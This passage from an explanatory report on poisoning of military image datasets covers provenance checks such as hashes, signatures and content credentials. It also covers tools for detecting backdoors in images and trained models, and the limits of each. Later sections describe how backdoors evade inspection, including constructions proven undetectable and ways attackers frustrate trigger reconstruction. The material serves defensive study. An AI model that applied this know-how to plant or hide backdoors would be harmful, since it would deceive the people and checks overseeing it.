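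A percentage cap on images per contributor doesn't protect large datasets against an attack that needs only a fixed number of images, since 1% of five million frames is 50,000. A cap of ten images would force the attacker to use 25 contributors whatever the size of the dataset, if the developer can tell real people from duplicate accounts. It would also rule out bulk sources such as Abedin and colleagues' Kaggle dataset, unless the developer could trace the images to the people who took them.

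## What provenance checks can and cannot prove

A limit on images per contributor works only if the developer knows who supplied each image. Provenance, the record of where an image came from, who handled it and what they changed, can show this. Provenance checks also happen before training, so they test the first half of the fifth premise, that checks made before training miss the alteration.

People who ask whether an image is authentic often run four questions together:

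- Origin: did the file come from the named source?
- Integrity: has anyone altered it since?
- Scene: does it show what it seems to show?
- Label: is the annotation right?

Suppose a trusted soldier photographs an inflatable tank, nobody alters the file, and an annotator labels it "tank". The image's origin and integrity are sound, but the scene is deceptive and the label is wrong. Most provenance technology checks only origin and integrity.

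### From a hash to a content credential

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. As a toy example, take a picture of three pixels with brightness values of 10, 20 and 26. Multiply them by 1, 2 and 3, add the results and keep the remainder after dividing by 31:

(1 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 26) mod 31 = 128 mod 31 = 4

If somebody brightens the last pixel to 27, the hash becomes 7. This function is easy to defeat, because a picture with the values 13, 20 and 25 also has a hash of 4. With a modern cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that have the same hash.

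A developer who records an image's hash can recalculate it later to see whether the image has changed. But this check will miss the change if an intruder replaces both the image and the recorded hash, because the two will match.

A digital signature closes that gap. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a matching public key. In RSA, a common signature system, a toy private key might be 7 and the public key 3, both with the divisor 33. The signer raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder:

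4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. The recipient uses the public key to reverse the step, which gives 16³ mod 33 = 4, and compares that result with the hash of the picture that arrived. The altered picture would fail because its hash is 7. Real RSA keys can have more than 1,200 digits, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. To establish the file's origin, the recipient also has to know whose key it is. They can get this from a certificate, which is a statement linking the public key to a name, signed by an organisation they already trust.

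Content credentials combine these tools. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google, Sony and the BBC, publishes the standard. C2PA (2025) describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. When a camera takes a picture, it records statements about the file, known as assertions. One lists actions such as "created", and another holds the image's hash.
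2. The camera ties the assertions together and signs them.
3. An independent authority adds a timestamp, which shows that the signed file existed by then. A camera without a connection can get the timestamp later, provided its certificate has not expired.
4. If someone crops the picture, the editing program lists the original as an ingredient, records the crop, hashes the new version and signs again.
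5. A verification program recalculates the hash, checks the signatures, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the identity of the signer, which under the current rules is a camera or a piece of software. According to IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, a person or publisher who wants to vouch for the content adds a second signature with a separate certificate. A drone's credential might therefore identify the drone but not its crew.

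The history in a credential can also have gaps. C2PA accepts that somebody may change a file without updating the record and that a later signer may issue a new credential. Anyone who then relies on the file is trusting that signer. If Yandex had signed the map containing the copied forest, the signature would have been valid.

| | Origin | Integrity | Scene | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | Yes, if the recorded hash is safe | No | No |
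| Digital signature | Yes, if the key is still secret | Yes, from the moment of signing | No | No |
| Content credential | Yes for the device or software, sometimes for the publisher | Yes, with a list of declared edits | Only indirectly, through details such as time and place | No |

A developer could include the label in the signed data, since C2PA allows custom assertions. The signature would show who labeled a vehicle a "truck" and that nobody had changed the label later, which would help an investigator trace a saboteur, but it would not show whether the label was correct.

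### The Nikon case

Nikon introduced content credentials on its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let him obtain a valid credential for a picture from an uncertified camera. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

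The signature on the pug image was mathematically valid. It came from a genuine Nikon certificate, and nobody had changed the file after signing. But the scene in the image never happened, so anyone who took the signature as proof of it would have been wrong.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, but Horshack's fake images still passed because the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default. The images failed once he forced the tools to check. PetaPixel notes that Nikon could not change the default itself, because other people maintain the tools. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service.

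Nikon told early users that the credentials on their existing images no longer counted as proof of provenance, even if the images were genuine.

A developer who verifies each training image only once, on arrival, would keep any image whose certificate the issuer later revoked. It is safer to store the credential with the image and check it again before every round of training.

The problem extends beyond one camera model. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image that a verification site accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel phone camera. That camera has the highest security rating C2PA's programme currently defines. A signature from a consumer device is therefore weak evidence that an image is authentic if a state wants to forge such signatures.

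### Cameras, phones and drones

By July 2026, Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony had released cameras that could produce content credentials, according to IPTC. Google's Pixel phones could too, and the broadcaster France Télévisions was signing its daily television news. IPTC's list of examples includes no drone manufacturers or satellite operators. The list isn't exhaustive, but it suggests the technology has spread mainly through journalism and consumer software.

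Signed video arrived later than signed photographs. Sony introduced the first C2PA system for camera video in October 2025, initially for five models, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025). Sony's service for individual photographers covered only still images as of December 2026, according to the company's *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

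Provenance checks for live video are further behind. C2PA has published a specification for them, but as of July 2026 IPTC knew of no system in regular use. This is a serious gap for Ukraine, because much of its drone video reaches DELTA as live streams.

Fixed security cameras may be the first to adopt signed video. *ONVIF media signing add-on for IP security products* reports that ONVIF, which sets standards for networked security cameras, has issued a release candidate for signing video. Each camera signs its video at the point of capture with its own key, according to Security Sales & Integration's *ONVIF and the C2PA Announce Digital Video Collaboration*. Avengers has also collected CCTV video, so such signatures could one day tie a frame to a particular street camera.

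Drones would be harder to equip with signing keys because the enemy recovers so many of them. An army would have to treat the key in a lost drone as stolen, revoke its certificate, and trust only video from that drone with an independent timestamp from before the loss. Without the timestamp, whoever extracted the key could sign new footage and backdate it. The crew's ground station could sign the video instead, which would keep the key away from the front line. But that signature would protect only what the station received, so an attacker who interfered with the radio link could alter the video before it was signed.

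Sony's cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional, which should catch somebody photographing a fake image on a screen. An inflatable tank would still pass, because it is three-dimensional.

### Signing satellite images

*On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data* (Crosby and Brenning, Sandia National Laboratories, 2022) gives the fullest public design for a signing satellite. It lists six things a customer has to be able to trust: the time, the sensor's location, orientation and view, and the image's origin and content. The last two correspond to the origin and integrity questions here, and the other four help with the scene. None of the six concerns the label, which somebody adds after the image arrives.

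Crosby and Brenning propose a sealed device that reads each image straight from the satellite's sensor, before it reaches the operator's computer. The device has its own clock and motion sensor. It signs the image together with the time, location and orientation, and includes the hash of the previous image. A customer who receives the whole sequence can notice if one image is missing or if two images have the same predecessor.

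Two tests would check the device after launch. In one, a trusted ground station sends the device a random number and measures how long it takes to return the number in encrypted form. A radio signal takes about 3.3 milliseconds to travel to a satellite 500 kilometres overhead and back. A much slower reply, after allowing for processing time, could mean that the satellite had passed the request to a device elsewhere.

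In the other test, a team on the ground shines a coded light at the satellite and later looks for it in the signed image. If the light appears in the right place at the right time, the sensor was viewing the real ground, not an invented scene.

Neither test deals with decoys. Crosby and Brenning acknowledge that staging is always a risk in satellite photography, because the operator does not control the scene. They think hiding an object from a satellite is usually impractical, because the adversary rarely knows exactly when the satellite will take a picture. That argument does not apply to decoys, which can stay on the tarmac for months.

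A more immediate difficulty is that ordinary processing, such as correcting an image for terrain and haze, changes its pixels and invalidates the signature. Crosby and Brenning suggest making these corrections inside the sealed device or leaving them to the customer. Another option is to certify the processing software. Churchyard's *Testbed-20* describes a demonstration for the Open Geospatial Consortium, a standards body, in which a program accepted an image only if it had a valid certificate, recorded what it did, and issued a new certificate for the result. The certificates were stored outside the image, so existing file formats did not have to change. Contributors included Britain's defence science laboratory and the EU Satellite Centre.

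These projects are prototypes and demonstrations. Crosby and Brenning planned to test their hardware on the International Space Station in early 2023. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a project that uses hash-based signatures to trace Earth observation data from its origin to the finished product. This method was chosen partly to resist future quantum computers. The RSA signatures in the Sandia prototype would not resist them.

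Commercial operators appear to rely mostly on older safeguards. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that established companies deliver images with metadata on the sensor, date, location and chain of custody, which covers every step from order to delivery. The metadata is useful evidence, but the customer has to trust the company that wrote it.

### Footage without credentials

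Most of the footage described in earlier sections has no credentials and cannot acquire them retrospectively. The operators of the volunteer archive OCHI could hash and sign every file today. This would protect the archive from now on, but the signatures would not show what happened to a file before it was signed.

Captured video has the same limit. If soldiers find a memory card in a downed Russian drone, they can sign a copy at once and record where they found it, so that nobody on their own side can alter it unnoticed. But they cannot rule out that the enemy prepared the card to mislead them. Even a valid signature from the drone would show only that someone with a Russian key had signed the video.

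Social media platforms often remove credentials from images. They resize and recompress uploads, so the file no longer matches its hash even when the image looks the same. LinkedIn displays an icon on images that have credentials but strips the credentials from the displayed copy, so a developer who saves that copy cannot check its provenance.

C2PA offers two ways to recover a lost credential. The creator can embed an invisible watermark in the image, or a service can calculate a fingerprint, a set of image features that survives small changes. Either can lead back to a copy of the credential if one was stored. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches, since they are approximate. IPTC warns that both methods produce false matches and miss real ones, and that neither fully protects against malicious actors.

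A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of forgery. IPTC hopes that audiences will eventually treat it as a warning sign, but in a war zone today, that would cast suspicion on almost every genuine drone video.

Suppliers sometimes remove provenance data deliberately. Location and capture time can endanger the person behind the camera, and few tools yet support the standard's method for redacting these details. IPTC advises news publishers to strip all earlier credentials and sign the published version themselves. A defence ministry that anonymises its crews' footage could do the same and keep the crews' identities in its own records to trace any bad batch.

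### The NSA-led guidance

The US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. Its intended readers include defence companies and owners of US national security systems. It covers all kinds of data, so applying it to vehicle images takes some interpretation.

The guidance asks developers to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, sign it on arrival, and keep it in a log that allows additions but no unrecorded changes. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. A developer who permanently saves a cropped or flipped copy of an image should log the copy as a new entry and note the change. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole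 database.

Such a log would help most against an intruder or insider who quietly changes stored images. It would also preserve the record of which supplier provided each image, which an investigator needs to remove one supplier's images and retrain the model. But a log preserves whatever the developer puts into it, including a poisoned image that passed the first inspection. According to the guidance, subtle edits are harder to stop when they look valid to human reviewers.

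For data from the open web, the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept a captioned picture only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. This rule works badly for battlefield pictures, because a genuine photograph of a new vehicle may exist in only one place and a popular fake can spread to hundreds of pages within a day. Counting copies is useful only if the sources obtained the picture independently.

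The guidance also recommends that buyers consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to provide a formal certificate that the product is free from known compromised data. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, because a supplier who never checked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

Two other recommendations fit poorly with what researchers know about backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, but Souly and colleagues found later that year that extra clean text did little to stop a backdoor in language models. The agencies also treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of attack and gradual ones as a likely sign of drift, but a backdoor would cause neither kind of change until the trigger appeared.

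None of this is compulsory. CISA's alert accompanying the guidance, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), "encouraged" defence companies and system owners to review it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, an earlier sheet from the NSA and its allies, described provenance standards as nascent but urged organisations to start preparing.

Later publications still treat binding rules as a goal. In April 2026 Hershkovitz recommended that government agencies require provenance controls when datasets and models are created, not only when they are deployed. In July, Mark Ginsberg's opinion article in Breaking Defense, *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, called for provenance standards for any model used in defence or intelligence. He argued that the Pentagon's plans to train models on classified data would cover only models built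 for the government, not the wider range analysts use. Classified rules may go further than the public documents.

### Checks that need no signature

A developer can learn a lot about unsigned footage by checking who sent it. Verified accounts, such as those behind Ukraine's Diia login, are most useful when combined with a limit on contributions, because the developer can then count people instead of accounts.

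The limit has to apply to whatever the attacker would find hardest to multiply. A limit per military unit is stronger than one per person, though it would also discard genuine footage from the most active units.

Analysts can check what an image shows directly by comparing it with one from an independent sensor. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, on 29 January 2026, news reports used a picture with AI-generated smoke and fire. Vantor had photographed the airport from its GeoEye-1 satellite that day. Its analysts compared features on the ground and found that the picture showed a different airport.

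Analysts can use a sensor's known properties to detect an altered picture without waiting for another satellite pass. On 28 February a Chinese company, MizarVision, posted a colour image of a burning ship at an Iranian naval base. It closely resembled a picture that Vantor had released that day from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. Vantor concluded that somebody had coloured its picture with AI. Analysts can also check published orbital data, because a picture cannot be genuine if the satellite said to have taken it was below the horizon at the stated time.

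Such comparisons work better for airports than for tanks. A vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour could be 60 kilometres away when a satellite passes three hours later, so its absence from the satellite image would prove nothing. Footage of the same vehicle from a second drone at the same moment would be better evidence, but few clips are likely to have a match. Comparing only the surroundings is not enough either. Geolocation failed to expose Russia's altered flag-raising videos because the settlements in them were real.

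The second sensor also has to work differently from the first. Images from two optical satellites will show the same painted bomber and mislead the analyst, whereas radar may reveal the paint. Geoawesome, a website on mapping technology, therefore recommends comparing satellite images with earlier and later ones, and with data from other types of sensor and independent providers.

Quarantine means keeping images from a new source out of training until someone has had time to check them. During the delay, others may expose a fake, or later images may contradict it. A patient attacker could defeat quarantine by sending genuine pictures for months before the first altered one, so even trusted sources need occasional checks. The delay also does the most harm with images of new equipment, which developers need quickly.

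### The cost of rejecting unsigned footage

A developer could avoid many of these judgements by accepting only signed imagery. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 clips, of which 500 have valid signatures and 20 are poisoned. If all the poisoned clips are unsigned, the rule removes all 20 along with 9,480 genuine clips, or 474 genuine clips for each poisoned one.

The clips that remain would also come disproportionately from units with new cameras and good connections, and perhaps from quieter parts of the front. Even without an attacker, a model trained on them might miss vehicles in conditions that only the rejected clips showed.

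Worse, the rule could help an attacker who obtained one signing camera. If the 20 poisoned clips were among the 500 signed ones, rejecting all unsigned clips would raise the poisoned share from 0.2% to 4%. If the attack were plain mislabelling, the developer would also have discarded many of the correct examples that counteract the wrong ones.

Scarce signed footage is better used in the test set, which can be smaller than the training set and has to be more trustworthy. Developers can still train on unsigned footage if they set limits on each source and keep a record that lets them remove a source later. Hershkovitz similarly argues that the practical goal is to know where data came from and how much confidence they deserve, not to achieve perfect trust.

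Whether the first half of the fifth premise holds therefore depends on the type of manipulation. Developers who keep and check signed hashes have a good chance of discovering that an attacker has replaced a stored file. But a staged scene or false label can pass every cryptographic check, and is likely to be caught only by people who know the scene independently or by comparison with data from other sensors.

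| Manipulation | Hashes, signatures and credentials | Verified contributors and limits | Independent sensor or satellite pass | Quarantine of new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposted fake | Weak: genuine reposts usually lack credentials too | Limits the number of fakes, but identifies only the person who reposted them | Strong if it covers the same place at the right time | Useful: others may expose the fake |
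| Altered archive | Strong for changes after signing, none for changes before it | Little help: the supplier is already trusted | Strong for buildings and other fixed features | Little help with an established supplier |
| Staged scene | None: the image is authentic | Little help: the photographer may be honest | Strong if the sensor can tell the decoy from the real object | Some help if later images reveal the decoy |
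| Wrong label | Identifies the annotator if labels are signed, but not the error | Limits the damage one annotator can do | Helps only if it reveals what the object is | Gives reviewers time, but detects nothing itself |
| Dishonest insider | Preserves a trail, but accepts whatever the insider may legitimately sign | Limits the damage and helps with tracing | Can expose an invented scene, but rarely a small alteration to a real one | Little help: the insider is not a new source |

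## Finding poisoned images and models by inspection

A frame with a valid signature from a trusted crew can still be poisoned. The second half of the fifth premise is that developers also miss the alteration when they inspect the images and the trained model.

### Looking for patches in the pixels

The TNO researchers whose backdoor worked poorly on military vehicles also built a tool for finding the patches it used. Liezenga and colleagues based the tool, AutoDetect, on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect works in four steps:

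1. The autoencoder rebuilds an image of 320 by 320 pixels, and the software measures the error at each pixel.
2. The software averages the error over every area of 25 by 25 pixels.
3. It does the same for a small set of clean images and fits a bell curve to their area errors, which gives the normal range.
4. It takes the worst area of the new image and flags the image if that error lies above a chosen percentile of the normal range. The researchers suggest the 95th or higher.

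The tool uses the worst area because a 25-pixel patch covers only 0.6% of the picture and would barely change the average for the whole image. For the same reason, the tool can miss smaller patches. Suppose the area errors in clean images average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so the 95th percentile is 13.3, and pixels in a patch have an error of 30. A 25-pixel patch fills a whole area and raises its error to 30. A 10-pixel patch fills 16% of an area and raises its error only to 13.2, so the image passes.

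A developer who sets the threshold at the 95th percentile still has to measure the false-alarm rate separately. The rate isn't necessarily 5% of clean images, because each image contains 87,616 overlapping areas and a single area, the most suspicious one, is enough to flag it.

The researchers scored the tools by AUROC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1.

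| Tool | COCO | TNO's military vehicles | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

The TRACE figures come from its own developers. PAD needs no clean images, but it ran so slowly that the TNO team tested it on only a tenth of COCO. PaDiM was developed for factory inspection, as were three other methods that did no better than guessing on COCO. These methods suit production lines, where every picture shows nearly the same object.

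The test favoured AutoDetect. Every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half the test images were poisoned. All the patches were visible, and they were the same width as the areas over which the software averaged its errors. With 15-pixel patches, the score on COCO fell to 0.527. Averaging over smaller areas raised it to 0.831, but a defender would not normally know the patch size. Low-contrast patches were also harder to find.

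AutoDetect needs some clean images from the developer's field, though 99 were enough for the military dataset. Crosshairs and flight data overlaid on drone video could cause extra false alarms unless the clean images contain them too.

The researchers do not expect AutoDetect to find poisoning that uses no patch. It also does not check labels, and false labels seem to have caused most of the damage in TNO's own attack. It would therefore miss an attack that used the same false labels without the patch.

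### Responses inside the model

An image that looks ordinary may still produce an unusual response inside a model. A developer can look for such responses by training a model on the suspect data, running every training image through it and recording the output of one of its later layers. Abbasi and colleagues describe two early methods of this kind, both from 2018.

The method known as spectral signatures compares all images that share a label. If rᵢ is the list of numbers for image i, r̄ is the average list and v is the direction in which the lists vary most, each image gets the score

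((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The developer removes the images with the highest scores. This works only if poisoning causes the largest variation. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images with that label, and d the distance between the average poisoned response and the average clean one. Poisoning then adds variance of

ε(1 − ε)d²

Suppose d is 5 and the clean images have a variance of 1 in the same direction. In another direction, ordinary differences between trucks seen from the front and from the side produce a variance of 2. If 10% of the truck images are poisoned, the variance in the first direction rises to 3.25 and the method finds the poisoned images. If 250 of 500,000 are poisoned, the variance rises only to 1.01, and the method instead removes clean images of trucks photographed from unusual angles.

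SPECTRE, a refinement from 2021, first estimates how clean images vary, then rescales the responses so that this variation is equal in every direction. In the example, rescaling reduces the clean images' variance from 2 to 1, and even a small excess above that could stand out if there are enough images to measure it.

Activation clustering splits the model's responses to the images under each label into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious. Like spectral signatures, it needs no clean reference set. But unpoisoned images can also form two groups. If most trucks in a dataset have summer camouflage, the software might discard the images of trucks painted for winter.

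Han and colleagues tested activation clustering and SPECTRE against four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacks altered 10% of the images in one class, or 1% of the whole set. The table shows the attack success rate after each method removed the images it flagged as suspicious. The last column shows results for SAGE, the researchers' own method.

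| Attack | No cleaning | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

Both older methods largely stopped Narcissus. Activation clustering had almost no effect on the three Wicked attacks, which use familiar kinds of trigger but select which images to alter. Another recent method, FLARE, cut the success of all four attacks to about 10% or less. But it also discarded so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%, too low for the model to be useful.

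Abbasi and colleagues add that such methods can also miss triggers that differ from image to image or affect many layers slightly. Most of the tests used classifiers. In a detector, one image may contain a poisoned tank and three normal trucks, so a developer would probably have to compare responses box by box.

### Starting from a few confirmed cases

SAGE compares suspect images with a small set that experts have already checked. The standard set for CIFAR-10 had only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, and the software measures the similarity sᵢⱼ between suspect image i and checked image j. It then calculates

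ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τsᵢⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

Here gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned checked image and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if the result is 0.5 or more. For example, suppose τ is 13 and the suspect image has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the 20 clean images. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned images is 0.9, the result is 0.83 and SAGE removes it. If that similarity is 0.75, the result is 0.41 and SAGE keeps it.

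SAGE did best against attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and cut the attack success rate to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, and roughly a third to a half of these were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still cut the attack success rate from 30% to 10%.

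A military developer would struggle to obtain the two confirmed poisoned images SAGE needs. If 500 frames in five million were poisoned, reviewers picking frames at random would have to look at about 20,000 to find two. They would need about 143,000 if they recognised only 14% of the poisoned frames they saw, roughly the rate Han and colleagues cite for professional annotators. SAGE is therefore more useful once an investigation has found part of an attack, for instance in captured files.

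An attacker could make the poisoned images less alike. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this would undermine the method's main assumption, but they did not test it, or what happens if one of the supposedly clean images is poisoned. They cite a study in which five other methods that rely on a clean reference set all failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of those methods perform worse than guessing. The study did not cover AutoDetect, but anyone using it should check its 99 reference images carefully.

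The clean examples also have to cover every class. With randomly picked examples, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. A military team would need checked images of each vehicle type, including rare ones.

### Rare poison and false alarms

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when poisoned images are rare. The following figures are illustrative. A dataset has five million frames, of which 500 are poisoned, and the software flags 90% of the poisoned frames and 5% of the clean ones. If π is the poisoned share, r the share of poisoned frames that the software catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

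rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The software catches 450 poisoned frames and raises 249,975 false alarms, so about one alarm in 557 is correct. At ten seconds per alarm, checking them all would take almost 700 hours, and the 50 poisoned frames the software missed would remain in the dataset. If half the images were poisoned, as in TNO's test, 95% of the same software's alarms would be correct.

Sorting the frames by source first can improve these odds. Suppose the developer uses provenance records to identify 50,000 frames from new or unverified sources and scans only those.

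| Frames scanned | Poisoned frames among them | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000,000 | 500 | 450 | 249,975 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 from doubtful sources, if most of the poison is there | 400 | 360 | 2,480 | 12.7% |
| 50,000 from doubtful sources, if little of it is there | 50 | 45 | 2,498 | 1.8% |

In the middle row, one alarm in eight is correct, and reviewers can check all the alarms in a working day. The other 100 poisoned frames came from trusted sources, so the developer would still need to scan the frames from those sources with a stricter setting. If that setting caught half of the poisoned frames there and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, it would add 50 correct alarms and about 4,950 false ones.

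Developers can also count alarms per source. A source that supplied 1,000 clean frames would cause about 50 alarms, while one with 100 poisoned frames among its 1,000 would cause about 135. Such a difference is a reason to examine the source, even before anyone reviews its frames individually. A high count doesn't prove poisoning, because an honest crew whose camera prints a bright crosshair on every frame might cause 1,000 alarms. An attacker who spread the poisoned images thinly over many contributors would be hard to spot this way.

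False alarms are much less of a problem in a small dataset. If 250 of 1,456 images were poisoned, the same software would raise 225 correct alarms and about 60 false ones. Inspection is therefore a serious obstacle to an attack that has to alter a large share of a small dataset, but much less of one when the attack needs only a few hundred frames in a large archive.

### Inspecting the finished model

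Developers who cannot inspect the training images can still examine the finished model. The US research programme TrojAI focused on this case. In its contests, teams submitted software to detect backdoors in a series of models hidden from the teams.

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters. It is fast and does not require running the model on any images, but it works best when the inspector has similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. It also becomes much less effective as models get larger.

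Trigger reconstruction was arguably the more successful approach. The software searches for a pattern p, and a mask m marking the pixels it covers, that together make the model give the answer t for many clean images:

minimise Σ L(F_Θ((1 − m)xᵢ + mp), t) + λ × (size of m)

The last term, with weight λ, penalises large patterns, because a big enough picture of a truck pasted over a tank would make almost any model answer "truck". A very small pattern is suspicious. If the software has to change 900 pixels to make the model label other objects "tank" and 1,000 to make it label them "car", but only 60 for "truck", the model may have a backdoor that produces the answer "truck". Unlike an ordinary test, this search can find a trigger that is in none of the test images.

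Searching a detector takes longer than searching a classifier because the software has to consider many boxes as well as many pairs of classes. Several tools designed for classifiers took an average of 50 hours per detector, in a contest that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, first picks the most likely pairs of classes and then focuses on the boxes that respond most strongly. It finished in a few hundred seconds. On 594 detectors, about half of them with backdoors, its average accuracy was 94%, against 61% for the adapted classifier tools. The best AUROC scores for trigger reconstruction in two of the programme's detector rounds were 0.96 and 0.93.

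Inspectors can mistake natural Trojans, the shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, for planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that suitable patches can fool clean object detectors more than half the time. The triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from real backdoors often work only 50% to 70% of the time. Because the success rate alone doesn't distinguish natural Trojans from backdoors, ODSCAN also considers how confident the object detector is.

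Contest scores may not carry over to a new model either. When the programme's evaluators ran detection software from one image-classification round on models from other rounds, much of it did considerably worse. Backdoors can also be harder to detect when they are weak, meaning their triggers work less reliably. Four tools had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but at least one did about as well as guessing on models with weaker backdoors. That comparison used only 12 models with weak backdoors, and the scores of tools from another language round fell only slightly.

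Reconstruction generally relies on the trigger being small and looking much the same each time. It can fail if the trigger is large, varies between images or resembles ordinary objects, or if several triggers lead to the same answer. Researchers in the programme also showed that an attacker can shape a backdoor to frustrate the search. Reconstruction cannot find plain mislabelling, because it involves no trigger.

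Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. In one comparison from a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, the best method reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept 96% accuracy on clean images, but building it required 288 other classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Deleting suspicious parameters left a success rate of 24%, and doing the same to models without a backdoor reduced their accuracy to 51%. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. A developer who still has the training images and knows which batch was bad would do better to retrain without it.

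### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Better inspection software would not help find some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any inspector with limited computing power, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This includes every practical method but excludes trying all possible keys.

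Their first construction adds a digital signature check to a classifier. The check treats part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. Someone with the private key can slightly change any input to give it a valid signature, and the check then replaces the classifier's answer. Without the key, an inspector cannot find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. An inspector who can read the model's parameters might still notice the signature check.

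The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the agreed data but uses rigged random numbers. An inspector could distinguish these from genuine random numbers only by solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers believe are intractable. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. It does not cover working detectors, which have many layers and learn their weights from data.

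*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to some deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish these networks from ones without a backdoor. The method requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that neither exaggerate nor suppress differences too much. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one lets its owner find two very different inputs that the model treats as almost the same.

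In all these constructions, the attacker trains the model. Someone who only contributes images cannot rig the random numbers or add a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of them. Even so, a trace that is detectable in principle can be too faint to notice when only 250 of half a million images are poisoned.

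The results matter more to a company that accepts a finished model from a supplier it does not trust, since no inspection can prove such a model clean. The signature backdoor would be difficult to use in the field, though, because the attacker has to control the digital input precisely, and a painted panel filmed from a moving drone is unlikely to produce a valid signature.

### Training that tolerates some poisoned images

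Some training methods limit what poisoned images can do without trying to find them, and are proven to tolerate up to a certain number of them. In one such method, the developer gives every image a permanent number, uses the numbers to divide the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each image is in only one part, so altering it can change at most one model's vote. If 700 of 1,000 models answer "tank" and 300 answer "truck", altering 199 images in any way cannot change the result.

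Under this bound, a developer who wants to tolerate 250 altered images needs at least 501 models, even if all of them would agree without the altered images. Dividing TNO's 1,456 images among 501 models would leave each with about three to learn from. Five million frames would give each model nearly 10,000, which might be enough, but a cheap chip on a drone could not run 501 detectors at once. The guarantee also fails if all the models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, because the backdoor could then change every vote.

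Other methods add random noise during training, which can give guarantees against sufficiently small changes, but a large painted panel would probably exceed the limit. Abbasi and colleagues list certified defences as one of the field's persistent gaps, and Reese and colleagues call for more work on provable guarantees.

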